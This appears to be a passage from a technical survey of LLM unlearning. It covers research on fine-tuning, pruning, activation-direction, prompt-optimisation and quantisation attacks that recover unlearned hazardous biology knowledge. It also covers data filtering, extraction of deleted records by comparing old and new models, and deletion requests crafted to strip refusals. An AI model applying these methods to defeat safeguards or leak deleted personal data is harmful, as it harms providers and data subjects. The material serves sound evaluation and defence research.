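Principal component analysis finds patterns shared across the attacks' results and calculates how much of the variation each pattern explains. For example, if three attacks always produced gains in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, a single number for each model would be enough to calculate all three gains. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation across the 11 attacks, which suggests that many of the attacks exploit related weaknesses. The pattern that explained the most variation appeared to separate the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks from the rest.

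The figure probably overstates how predictable attacks are in general. All the models came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and most were snapshots from eight training runs. The results of the five prompt attacks were also highly correlated (0.78 to 0.97), so almost half of the columns contained much the same information.

The analysis can help developers of production models, who worry about prompts that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. For a harder test, team members from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, used a prompt attack they hadn't shared with their co-authors. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

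A developer could therefore use a fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what future prompts could recover, but the five exceptions show that it isn't an upper bound. The result comes from a few specific attacks, so it can underestimate the worst case even for prompts.

Adding tampering tests to prompt tests also improved Che and colleagues' predictions of how well the worst prompt attack would succeed. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The benefit didn't extend far beyond WMDP. For most attacks, tampering results on WMDP-Bio correlated only weakly with scores on a separate biology test from the Institute, after the team allowed for the overlap between the two tests.

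### Harmless text, missing weights and rounding

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) had already asked whether unlearning differs from ordinary safety fine-tuning once an attacker has the weights. They compared three versions of Zephyr 7B: one trained with RMU; one trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from unwanted answers; and one trained only to refuse questions about the hazardous topics.

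Before any of this training, the model answered 64.4% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. The table gives the accuracy of the three versions under different attacks.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from earlier layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pruning a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
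| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Unlearning did better than safety fine-tuning when the researchers read answers from earlier layers. RMU had little advantage otherwise, and it was the easiest of the three methods to undo with any of the last four attacks. NPO was the hardest to undo, but it also reduced general ability more than RMU did, lowering the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

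RMU is vulnerable to the removal of directions because it pushes the model's activations on all dangerous text towards one vector. The activations of the original and unlearned models therefore differ in a consistent way. Łucki and colleagues averaged this difference at each layer and removed the resulting direction while the model ran, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusals. Łucki's group also describes a version of the attack that doesn't require the original model.

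Li and colleagues had reported that RMU withstood GCG, a well-known prompt search. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU and recovered 24 points with the optimised text, so an evaluation that uses only standard attacks can overstate how well unlearning holds up. The attacker needs the model's weights to find the text, but could then give it to people who can only prompt the model.

Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples from the retain set also recovered most of what each version had lost, with a drop of less than 2 points on MMLU, and 1,000 examples recovered all of it. Hu and colleagues had reported earlier in 2024 that fine-tuning on a small amount of unrelated text could make an unlearned model produce harmful knowledge again. Because of this effect, often called benign relearning, a company could accidentally restore the knowledge while adapting a model to its own documents.

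In a 2024 study, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger separated the training facts from the test facts in another way. According to Łucki and colleagues, the pair fine-tuned models on some of the unlearned facts and tested them on others that didn't follow from the first. The models recovered the other facts too, whether they had been unlearned with RMU or either of two other methods. Doshi and Stickland recovered moderate amounts of knowledge from models unlearned with RMU, using only ordinary prompts with worked examples.

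Quantisation can have the same effect without any training text. It stores each weight with fewer digits, so that a model fits on a smaller computer. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Che and colleagues, found that this can make unlearning fail. This is probably because unlearning changes many weights only slightly, and rounding can erase those changes. For example, if unlearning moved a weight from 0.512 to 0.538, rounding to the nearest tenth would turn both values into 0.5. People who download open-weight models often quantise them for convenience, so this too could happen without an attacker.

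### Recovered, or taught again?

Fine-tuning can teach a model new knowledge, so a higher score afterward might mean that the attack taught the model the answers and that the unlearning had worked.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that this can happen even when the training and test questions appear unrelated. They used the TOFU benchmark, which consists of questions about invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a small model released before those authors were invented. The model therefore had no knowledge of them to recover. Fine-tuning it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors still significantly raised its accuracy on questions about different people.

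Feng and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the questions that are unrelated to the facts. For example, if the correct option were usually the longest, a model could learn to pick the longest option. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that the model had remembered the authors.

They also argue that an optimised prompt can itself supply information. The text that Łucki and colleagues placed before each question was 100 tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could encode about 100 × log₂ 32,000, or 1,500 bits. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, so the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions would need 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits, which could in principle fit in the text.

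A text with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. Łucki and colleagues optimised theirs on only six questions, and the search never used the answers to the rest. To test whether information could get into the text anyway, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model until it had memorised the WMDP-Bio answers, then optimised a text on that model using seven questions. Adding this text raised the original small model's accuracy on the whole test from 39.9% to 53.8%.

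The text may contain some of the memorised answers. But it may also have helped the small model use knowledge it already had, much as the best prompt attack helped the original Llama 3. Repeating the search on a copy that had never memorised the answers would show how much of the rise came from each effect.

For RMU, there is better evidence that the attacks recovered knowledge. Pruning only removes weights. The directions that restored Zephyr's accuracy to 64.7% were averages, and nobody had searched for directions that produced correct answers. In Che and colleagues' study, a single training step on 64 harmless passages raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio by 25 points, or over 300 extra correct answers. The passages could hardly have taught the model that many hazardous facts, and because they came from papers, they couldn't have taught it tricks for answering multiple-choice questions either.

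The evidence is weaker where recovery was partial, as with NPO, or where the training text came from the forget set. Some of the attacks on Llama 3 used text from the forget set, so they may have succeeded partly by teaching the model the knowledge rather than recovering it.

### A control that never saw the data

A control model can settle the question. It should have the same design and training as the unlearned model, except that it never saw the forget set, which makes it the model that exact unlearning would produce. The evaluator runs the same attack on both models and compares the gains.

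Here is an invented example, with accuracy on a test of the removed knowledge:

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 30% | 62% | 32 points |
| Control that never saw the data | 28% | 33% | 5 points |

The control had nothing to recover, so its 5-point gain must come from learning the subject or getting better at the test. The unlearned model gained 27 points more than that, which is evidence that unlearning left knowledge behind. If the control had instead risen to 58%, a gain of 30 points, only 2 points could be attributed to recovery, and the attack would have been a fast way to teach the subject to any model of this kind.

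The control starts at 28% instead of 25% because general biology helps with some of the questions. It therefore has to be as well trained as the unlearned model on everything except the hazardous biology. A control that knew less general biology might learn more slowly from the attack, which would make the unlearned model look worse than it was.

Neither Che and colleagues nor Łucki and colleagues ran their attacks on a control like this. Making one for Llama 3 would mean repeating Meta's pretraining without the hazardous material. Controls are easy to make only when the model first learns the facts through fine-tuning, as with facts about invented authors.

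*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a framework for models that handle both images and text, tested measures of unlearning on models whose exposure to the target knowledge was known. A good measure should distinguish models that have learned the target facts from those that haven't, and its result should still hold after quantisation and relearning. Of 13 measures, the one that best identified which models knew the facts did less well on the second requirement. BLEU, a simple count of matching word sequences, did best overall.

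### The format of the question

The same attack can also succeed or fail depending on how the evaluator obtains the model's answer. Che and colleagues used multiple-choice tests, as did Łucki and colleagues, who counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most likely as its answer. This can detect knowledge in a model that would refuse to answer, but it doesn't test whether the model can give the explanations that a person planning a biological attack would need.

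The optimised text gave 53.9% accuracy on WMDP-Bio when Feng and colleagues scored the model's choice of answer letter. When the model had to write out the answer, accuracy was 26.3% and the attack had helped little. Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar gap, especially against NPO. They restored accuracy to its original level when the evaluators compared answer letters, but not when the evaluators compared the probabilities of the full answers. The headline recoveries may therefore exaggerate how much help an attacker would get.

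Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually needed fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the text used for unlearning, such as when both were multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who uses a different format may therefore conclude that a model resists relearning in general, when it only resists relearning from text in that format.

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state how much information an attack could have added to the model and report results for several kinds of question. They also suggest memorisation tests as a minimum standard. If a model still reproduces a training text after unlearning, the unlearning has failed, whatever the other scores.

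Rankings of methods also vary between benchmarks. Gradient difference came second to last among the eight methods on Llama 3, but tied for the best overall score in Chen, He and colleagues' comparison of ten methods. That comparison tested the removal of personal profiles from models that handle images, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they make it risky to choose a method for hazardous biology based on another benchmark.

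Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed the field up to the middle of 2026 and sorted the results into three levels. In behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the information in reply to ordinary prompts. In attenuation, its internal activations contain less of the information. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one retrained without the data. They consider true forgetting the minimum for hazardous knowledge, and found no method that achieved it. They also concluded that WMDP, TOFU and similar benchmarks are good at detecting suppression but can't certify that the information has been removed.

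### Making relearning harder

If one training step can restore much of a subject, the unlearned weights must lie close to weights that still give the answers. One defence is to look for a place where the whole neighbourhood is safe. Let F be a loss that is low when the model fails on the forget set, and K a loss that is low when it keeps its other abilities. Ordinary unlearning lowers F at the weights θ themselves. A method that flattens the loss looks for

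min [max F(θ + δ)] + λ K(θ), with the maximum taken over every change δ no longer than ρ.

Suppose two unlearned models both have F = 0.1. A small change to the weights can raise F to 2.0 in one model, but only to 0.3 in the other. Ordinary unlearning ranks the two equally, while this method ranks the second higher, because an attacker has to change its weights more to recover the knowledge.

Chongyu Fan and co-authors reported in a 2025 paper that this idea, known as sharpness-aware minimisation, made unlearned models more resistant to relearning, including on WMDP. Unlike TAR, flattening aims to cover every sufficiently small change to the weights, whatever causes it, so it might also help against rounding. But it only aims to cover changes up to the limit ρ, and a longer fine-tuning run can move the weights out of the flat region.

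Other defences reshape the activations. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) found that 32 steps of relearning undid more than half the effect of SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. They suspected that forgotten and retained knowledge remained mixed inside the model, and that unlearning had only changed the output. Their method, CLReg, adds a term to the training loss that draws together different versions of a forget-set text and pushes them away from retain-set text. They report that this made the forgotten knowledge harder to recover by relearning. It also improved the unlearning score in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark they tried, though they define that score differently from Che and colleagues.

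The improved scores are weak evidence of resistance to attack, since representation rerouting also had an excellent score before anyone tampered with it. The relearning result is more relevant, but relearning is only one kind of tampering. Like CLReg, RMU separated dangerous text from everything else in the model's activations, which made RMU's effect easy to find and remove. CLReg separates them differently, and an attack designed for it would show whether it has the same weakness.

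## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can filter out text that teaches hazardous knowledge before pretraining, rather than try to remove the knowledge from a trained model. This produces the same model as exact unlearning would, without training twice. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, one on ordinary text and the others on text filtered to remove dangerous biology. They then attacked the filtered models by trying to teach them the biology that had been removed.

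The attacks on Llama 3 showed that training an unlearned model on even harmless text can restore its knowledge, because the facts are still in its weights. If the facts were never in the training data, the attacker has to supply them and train the model until it learns them, so the effort required should depend mainly on how much there is to learn.

### Keywords, then a classifier

The filter worked on whole documents. To build a list of keywords, O'Brien and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B about 15,000 papers from the WMDP forget set and had it pick out scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text. The final list had 6,178 terms. Software then searched every document for these terms and cleared for training any document with fewer than two, which was about 91% of the total. This search takes little computing power and needs no specialised chips.

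A small language model trained as a classifier could then check the documents the search had flagged. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. These included papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, because dangerous knowledge on the web doesn't always look like a scientific paper. If the classifier gave any part of a document more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous, the team removed the whole document.

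The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase, which used more scientific text. A second version used the classifier in the final phase only, and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total.

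In a test set that included web pages, the keywords caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but more than half of the documents they flagged were harmless, so the strict filter probably removed a lot of ordinary biology and medicine. When the team used the classifier in both phases and raised its threshold from about 1% to 50%, the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

Running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training a model, but proportionally more chip time. Filtering occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. The chips must have been working far below full speed during filtering, so a better-organised run should take fewer chip-hours.

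### What the filtered models still knew

The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full test, while random guessing should score 25%. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, which left 868. In a second version of the test, the model sees the question without the list of options, and the team checks which of the four answers it rates as the most likely continuation.

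| Filter | Multiple choice | Options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with the classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple-choice questions with the options shown, they still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, roughly half of the unfiltered model's 18-point margin. Some of their margin could come from knowledge that got past the filter, and some from skill at eliminating implausible options.

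General ability hardly changed. The higher average in the last row comes almost entirely from a 7-point gain on one reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

A filtered model might also score badly because the filter had removed multiple-choice questions it would have learned from. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 100,000 more documents of such questions. Both scores rose by about 2 points, and the gap between them remained.

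All these models were weak for their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half of the original WMDP-Bio questions. The unfiltered model scored 53%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72%. Filtering would keep more knowledge from a more capable model, but that model might also learn more from whatever the filter missed.

### Ten thousand steps of biology papers

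For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected copies of the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, either alone or combined with latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and had damaged models in earlier tests.

Neither approach was clearly better against attacks that did not change the models' weights. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple-choice questions and held up better when the prompt contained 16 sample questions with their answers. Filtering gave lower scores when the answer options were hidden and did better on average against an optimised prompt. When the attackers disturbed the models' activations, the best defence again depended on the test format.

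The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than the post-training safeguards did, by more than a factor of ten on the team's estimate. The attackers fine-tuned each model on the WMDP forget set four times, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA. Each run went through the set twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the filtered models resisted throughout. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

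The team tuned their attacks but acknowledge that a different attack could recover or teach more. Four runs are also few compared with the 40 trials per attack in TamperBench. The longest attack they tried ran for 10,000 steps, so the result doesn't show how many steps it would take to break the defence.

They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents full of false biology to the final phase of training. This slowed some attacks slightly, but more often raised the models' scores. The team suspects the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

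### Converting steps into time and money

Step counts from different studies are hard to compare because a step can contain any amount of text. In a list of earlier attacks that O'Brien and colleagues compiled, the longest attack by TAR's creators had 500 steps with up to 128 examples in each, or as many as 64,000 examples in total. Łucki and colleagues ran up to 3,000 steps with one example in each. The attack by TAR's creators had a sixth as many steps but may have used over 20 times as many examples.

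Money is a more useful unit for someone deciding whether to release a model. The fine-tuning attacks on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. If those 17 hours cover one run of 10,000 equally long steps, and a chip rents for $3 an hour (a round number chosen for this example), the run uses 34 chip-hours and costs $102. Each step takes about 6 seconds and costs about one cent.

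| Steps | Time on two chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 minutes | $0.16 |
| 300 | 31 minutes | $3 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 hours | $10 |
| 10,000 | 17 hours | $102 |

If the 17 hours instead cover all four runs, a full run costs about $26. This reading may be right, because the same amount of training would also cost about $26 at the team's pretraining speed.

The example agrees with Casper and colleagues' estimate of tens of dollars. They also think it possible to finish in minutes, which would take more hardware. If the work divided evenly, 64 chips could do the 34 chip-hours in about half an hour for the same total rent.

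Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same attack on a model with 70 billion parameters would cost about $1,000. A tenfold improvement in tamper resistance is a scientific advance, but here it may raise an attacker's cost from $10 to $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept this point, noting that anyone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands.

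The team thinks training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Based on what WMDP cost to build, they estimate that suitable data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. On that estimate, renting computing power is a tiny part of the attacker's budget. But the forget set consists of published papers, so an attacker would mainly be paying someone to choose them, which may become cheaper as language models get better at sorting documents. These papers cover only related knowledge, and data on truly dangerous procedures could be much harder to obtain. The team says nobody yet understands how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the harm it would enable. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether data is a meaningful barrier.

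Whatever the total, only one attacker has to pay it, since others can download the result.

### When the prompt contains the answer

Filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, while models with circuit breaking did badly even then. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the broadest protection, but every defence failed when an attacker fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract.

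The team argues that connecting a filtered model to a search engine may give a person little extra help, since that person could use the search engine directly. However, experts find better answers on the web than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would still be a worse research assistant than an unfiltered one, but they know of no direct test on large models.

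The weakness can be an advantage for a production model, because the provider could keep the removed knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted customers.

### What gets past a filter

Filters make mistakes, and even a small amount of missed text may matter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned basic French from short French phrases scattered through English documents. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so Casper and colleagues ask whether they will need stricter filters. Web text also comes in many languages, but the text that O'Brien's team filtered for the main phase of pretraining was in English. Mistakes are also expensive because a developer may discover them only after the training run is over.

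Even a perfect filter might not be enough if a model can infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. If one permitted document states that A causes B and another states that B causes C, a model trained on both may infer that A causes C, though no document states it. Experiments have shown that language models can sometimes combine scattered information in this way. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear when this produces dangerous abilities in practice, or how much text it takes.

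Results also vary by subject and by filter. Casper and colleagues report that filtering worked for whole fields of science but not for some narrower topics, and that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss appeared ineffective. OpenAI gave the model a browser in its attack, which may partly explain the gpt-oss result. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether a failure was due to filtering itself or to how the developer did it.

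Filtering is much less useful against behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien's team tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Pratyush Maini and co-authors, one of which was trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful requests than the other, and it was more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method but not to insult someone or agree to a bad request. Both models were small, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that filtering can't replace training a model to refuse.

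### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford tested a finer filter, which picks out individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers removed medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In another, the researchers replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

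They compared models by how well they predicted medical text. With the placeholder, the largest model did so badly that an ordinary model could have matched it with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. For a filter that removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

Document filtering did less well under fine-tuning. The researchers measured how much medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The placeholder model needed 13 times as much as a model unlearned with RMU, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien's team also filtered documents, but reported an advantage of more than ten times over post-training safeguards. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different safeguards, subjects,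 model sizes and measures of recovery. But the size of filtering's advantage depends on the set-up.

As models grew, attackers needed less fine-tuning, relative to the original pretraining, to overcome both filtering and RMU. The decline was steeper for RMU, so filtering's lead widened. The models in both studies are far smaller than gpt-oss, so it would be risky to extend either trend to that size.

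A filtered model can still learn to refuse questions about the removed subject, despite the worry that it wouldn't recognise them. After the same refusal training, the placeholder model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model did less well, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

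### Use by developers

Most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. In August 2025, researchers at Anthropic published experiments on filtering out text about weapons of mass destruction. But O'Brien and colleagues found no precise account from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic of what they had removed from their models' training data, how much, or how well the filtering had worked.

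In their 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues describe filtering as one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, but warn developers not to rely on it alone. They cite three studies as evidence that filtered models resist fine-tuning far better than models given safeguards after training. One of the three is by Maini and co-authors, but when O'Brien's team attacked their filtered model, it did little better than its unfiltered counterpart. The evidence that filtering is durable is therefore stronger for scientific knowledge than for harmful behaviour in general.

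Filtering also protects only the model trained on the filtered data. As long as comparable unfiltered models are available, an attacker can download one of those instead of teaching a filtered model the missing knowledge.

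## When a deletion request leaks data or weakens safeguards

Developers can filter out only the training data they already know to exclude. Personal data often becomes a problem later, when someone asks a provider to delete information about them, a right under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Exact unlearning, which retrains the model without the deleted data, is the most thorough response, but someone who kept the old model can compare it with the new one to find clues to the deleted text.

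In *Breaking the Gold Standard* (presented at NeurIPS as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*), Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) used this comparison to extract text that exact unlearning had removed. Other researchers have found that deletion requests can weaken a model's refusals, and that an attacker can use unlearning to alter a pretrained model so that it leaks the data later used to fine-tune it.

### How the old model gives the text away

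A model that has trained on a text gives its words higher probabilities than it otherwise would, though often not high enough to produce the text when asked. Retraining without the text lowers those probabilities again. Wu and colleagues treat the old model as a blend of the new model and the deleted text:

p_old ∝ p_new^(1 − λ) × q^λ,

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give to a possible next token, q is that token's probability according to the deleted text, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how strongly the old model learned the text. The attacker can see p_old and p_new and solve for q. Apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1,

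log q = log p_new + w (log p_old − log p_new), where w = 1/λ.

If w is 1, the formula simply returns the old model. A larger w exaggerates the difference between the two.

Suppose a deleted medical record said that a patient had diabetes. The attacker gives both models the start of the record, and only two next tokens are possible. In this invented case, w is 2:

| Next token | Old model | New model | Combined |
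|---|---|---|---|
| asthma | 60% | 80% | 36% |
| diabetes | 40% | 20% | 64% |

With w = 2, a token's score is its old probability squared, divided by its new one. The scores are 0.6² / 0.8 = 0.45 for "asthma" and 0.4² / 0.2 = 0.8 for "diabetes", which scale to 36% and 64%. Each model on its own ranks "asthma" first, perhaps because asthma was more common in the other records. Comparing the two models gives the right answer, "diabetes", because retraining halved its probability.

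The attack also excludes tokens that had extremely low probability under the old model. Otherwise, a chance difference between two tiny probabilities could give an implausible token a high score.

### Extraction rates after exact unlearning

In the formal threat model, a provider releases a model, removes some of the training data (the forget set) and releases a retrained version. The attacker has the weights or the output probabilities of both versions. They also know how each deleted passage begins and try to recover the rest word for word. In most tests, the attacker knew the first half of each passage.

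Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models from 2023, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, on BBC news articles, TOFU's profiles of invented authors, and harmless biology papers from the WMDP collection. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the pretrained models, leaving out a tenth of the data. This is exact unlearning only for the fine-tuning data, because they did not repeat the pretraining.

A more sensitive test used 1,000 patient records generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 of which were later deleted. The attacker might know only the patient's name, date of birth and date of visit.

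The table shows the share of deleted passages that each method reproduced in full. The baseline is the old model alone.

| Data | Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
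| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Medical records | One model | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

Exact unlearning worked as intended against anyone who had only the new model. The old model alone already leaked much of the text, and comparing it with the new model exposed more. The comparison more than doubled the leak rate for Phi-1.5 on news and biology, but added only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points for Llama 2. The gain was also smaller when the old model had trained on the data for longer, because a model that has memorised a passage well can often complete it without the comparison.

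In the medical test, the comparison exposed seven more patients out of 100. The researchers had trained the model on these records for 11 passes, compared with two or three in the other tests, and the extra passes would have encouraged memorisation. The records also followed a common template, so real notes might be harder to reproduce.

The choice of w favoured the attack, because the researchers used values that had worked well on the deleted news articles. A real attacker doesn't have the deleted text and would have to guess w or estimate it on a similar model. However, each result comes from a single answer per passage, so repeated attempts might recover more. Adding an existing method for extracting text from a single model raised the rate for Phi-1.5 on the invented authors from 12.0% to 15.3%, though this method also needed some of the retained training data.

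Wu and colleagues tried two defences. The first mixed unrelated text into the retraining data to make comparing the old and new models less revealing. Even ten times as much unrelated text as deleted text lowered the extraction rate only slightly, and it more than doubled the computation needed for retraining. The second added random noise to each training update. Enough noise reduced the extraction rate to roughly what an attacker could achieve with the old model alone, but left the new model barely better than it had been before fine-tuning. No defence that changes only the new model can reduce the leak further, because the attacker can always ignore the new model and query the old one.

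The noise was a rough version of differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. In its simplest form, adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most e^ε times more likely, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The limit weakens as more records change. If ε is 0.1 for one record, it is 10 for a batch of 100 deletions. The batch could then make an outcome up to e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely, so the guarantee provides very little protection.

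### Recovering text without knowing how it begins

Wu and colleagues' attacker has to know whose record to look for. *TRACE* (2026) removes this requirement for approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights. Its attacker needs the model's weights from before and after unlearning. Unlearning changes the embeddings of the tokens involved and leaves the others the same, so the attacker can compare the two versions to get a short list of words that the deleted text may contain. The attacker then assembles sentences that are much more probable under the old model than under the new one.

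It reproduced between 61% and 96% of the deleted samples in full across several models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, six unlearning methods and two benchmarks. A search that relied only on how natural the text seemed reproduced at most 47.5%.

Wu and colleagues found approximate unlearning less revealing than exact unlearning. On the invented authors, their comparison raised the rate for Phi-1.5 from 7.0% to at most 9.0%, apparently because approximate methods had damaged the new model and distorted the comparison. Their attack used only the models' output probabilities, while *TRACE* also used the embeddings. Retraining would probably change the embeddings of most common words, so the embeddings should be a much weaker clue after exact unlearning.

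### Who could hold both versions

With open weights, this is easy because anyone who downloaded the first version can keep it. Many people do so for innocent reasons, such as having fine-tuned it for their own work.

With a production model, the attacker must have saved output probabilities before the deletion. Wu and colleagues consider this realistic because someone may have already tried to extract the data and kept the results. But the attacker needs the old model's probabilities after every word chosen during the attack. In the diabetes example, an attacker who had queried only the old model would have saved the probabilities for the words after "asthma". Once comparing the two models leads them to choose "diabetes" instead, they need the old model's probabilities for the next word, but they can no longer query it. Saved results therefore support a weaker attack than the one in the experiments,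 unless the attacker had saved probabilities for many possible continuations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may not have saved enough.

Researchers also disagree about what providers do with old models. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that compliance typically requires a provider to take the original offline immediately, which prevents an attacker from comparing it with the updated model. According to *TRACE*, providers commonly keep old versions for audits and in case they need to undo an update. Both can be true if the provider withdraws the old model from service but keeps an internal copy, which only an employee or someone who stole it could use for an attack.

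Replacing a model on a server also leaves copies elsewhere unchanged. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, pointed out that some users are slow to install updates and that others may have copied the old version. They were thinking partly of the small models that suggest words on phone keyboards.

They also described a case in which the earlier version is public by design. If a company fine-tunes a public model on its own emails, any employee who can query the new version can compare it with the original. In one experiment, they trained a small network on Reddit comments and then retrained it with 940 newsgroup messages added. A search that compared the two networks ranked a phrase that occurred only six times in the messages as the second most likely continuation of the word "Turkey". The same search on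 the updated network alone did not place it in the top 10,000. These networks were tiny by current standards, but the researchers retrained some from scratch, which none of the newer studies did.

### Deletion requests that remove refusals

A person who submits a deletion request influences how the provider changes its model. Song, Kim and colleagues, in *Refusal Is Not an Option* (2025), studied an attacker who can only chat with a model and ask its provider to unlearn text. The attacker asks the provider to delete sentences in which the model refuses to help. If the provider complies, the model may stop refusing.

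The attack was tested on Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini, two open models from 2024, with four approximate unlearning methods. Before the attack, Llama gave harmful answers to 7.3% of 300 harmful requests and Phi to 5.0%. Afterwards, Llama's rate was between 32% and 67%, depending on the method, and Phi's reached 77.3%. Average scores on five tests of general ability fell by at most 2.4 points. With one method, gradient ascent, Phi mostly answered harmful requests with broken text, which doesn't help the attacker but is still bad for the provider.

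The attack works because approximate unlearning pushes a model away from whatever text is in the forget set, even if the model never trained on it. Exact unlearning wouldn't have this weakness, because a provider can't remove a document that isn't in the training data.

In a harder test, the provider accepted only requests that its classifiers recognised as containing personal data, fake news or copyrighted text. The researchers disguised the refusals by blending them with such material, and over 96% of the requests passed. The classifiers checked for this material but not for signs of an attack. After Llama unlearned these requests, its rate of harmful answers was between 35% and 61% with the methods that left its answers intact.

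Fifty requests from an attacker were enough to raise the rate about fivefold on average, and the attack still worked when legitimate requests outnumbered malicious ones ten to one.

Song and colleagues also simulated unlearning of GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.7% to 17.0%, a much smaller increase that they attribute mainly to safeguards around the running model. OpenAI's checks rejected three sets of openly harmful training data but accepted the refusals used to simulate unlearning.

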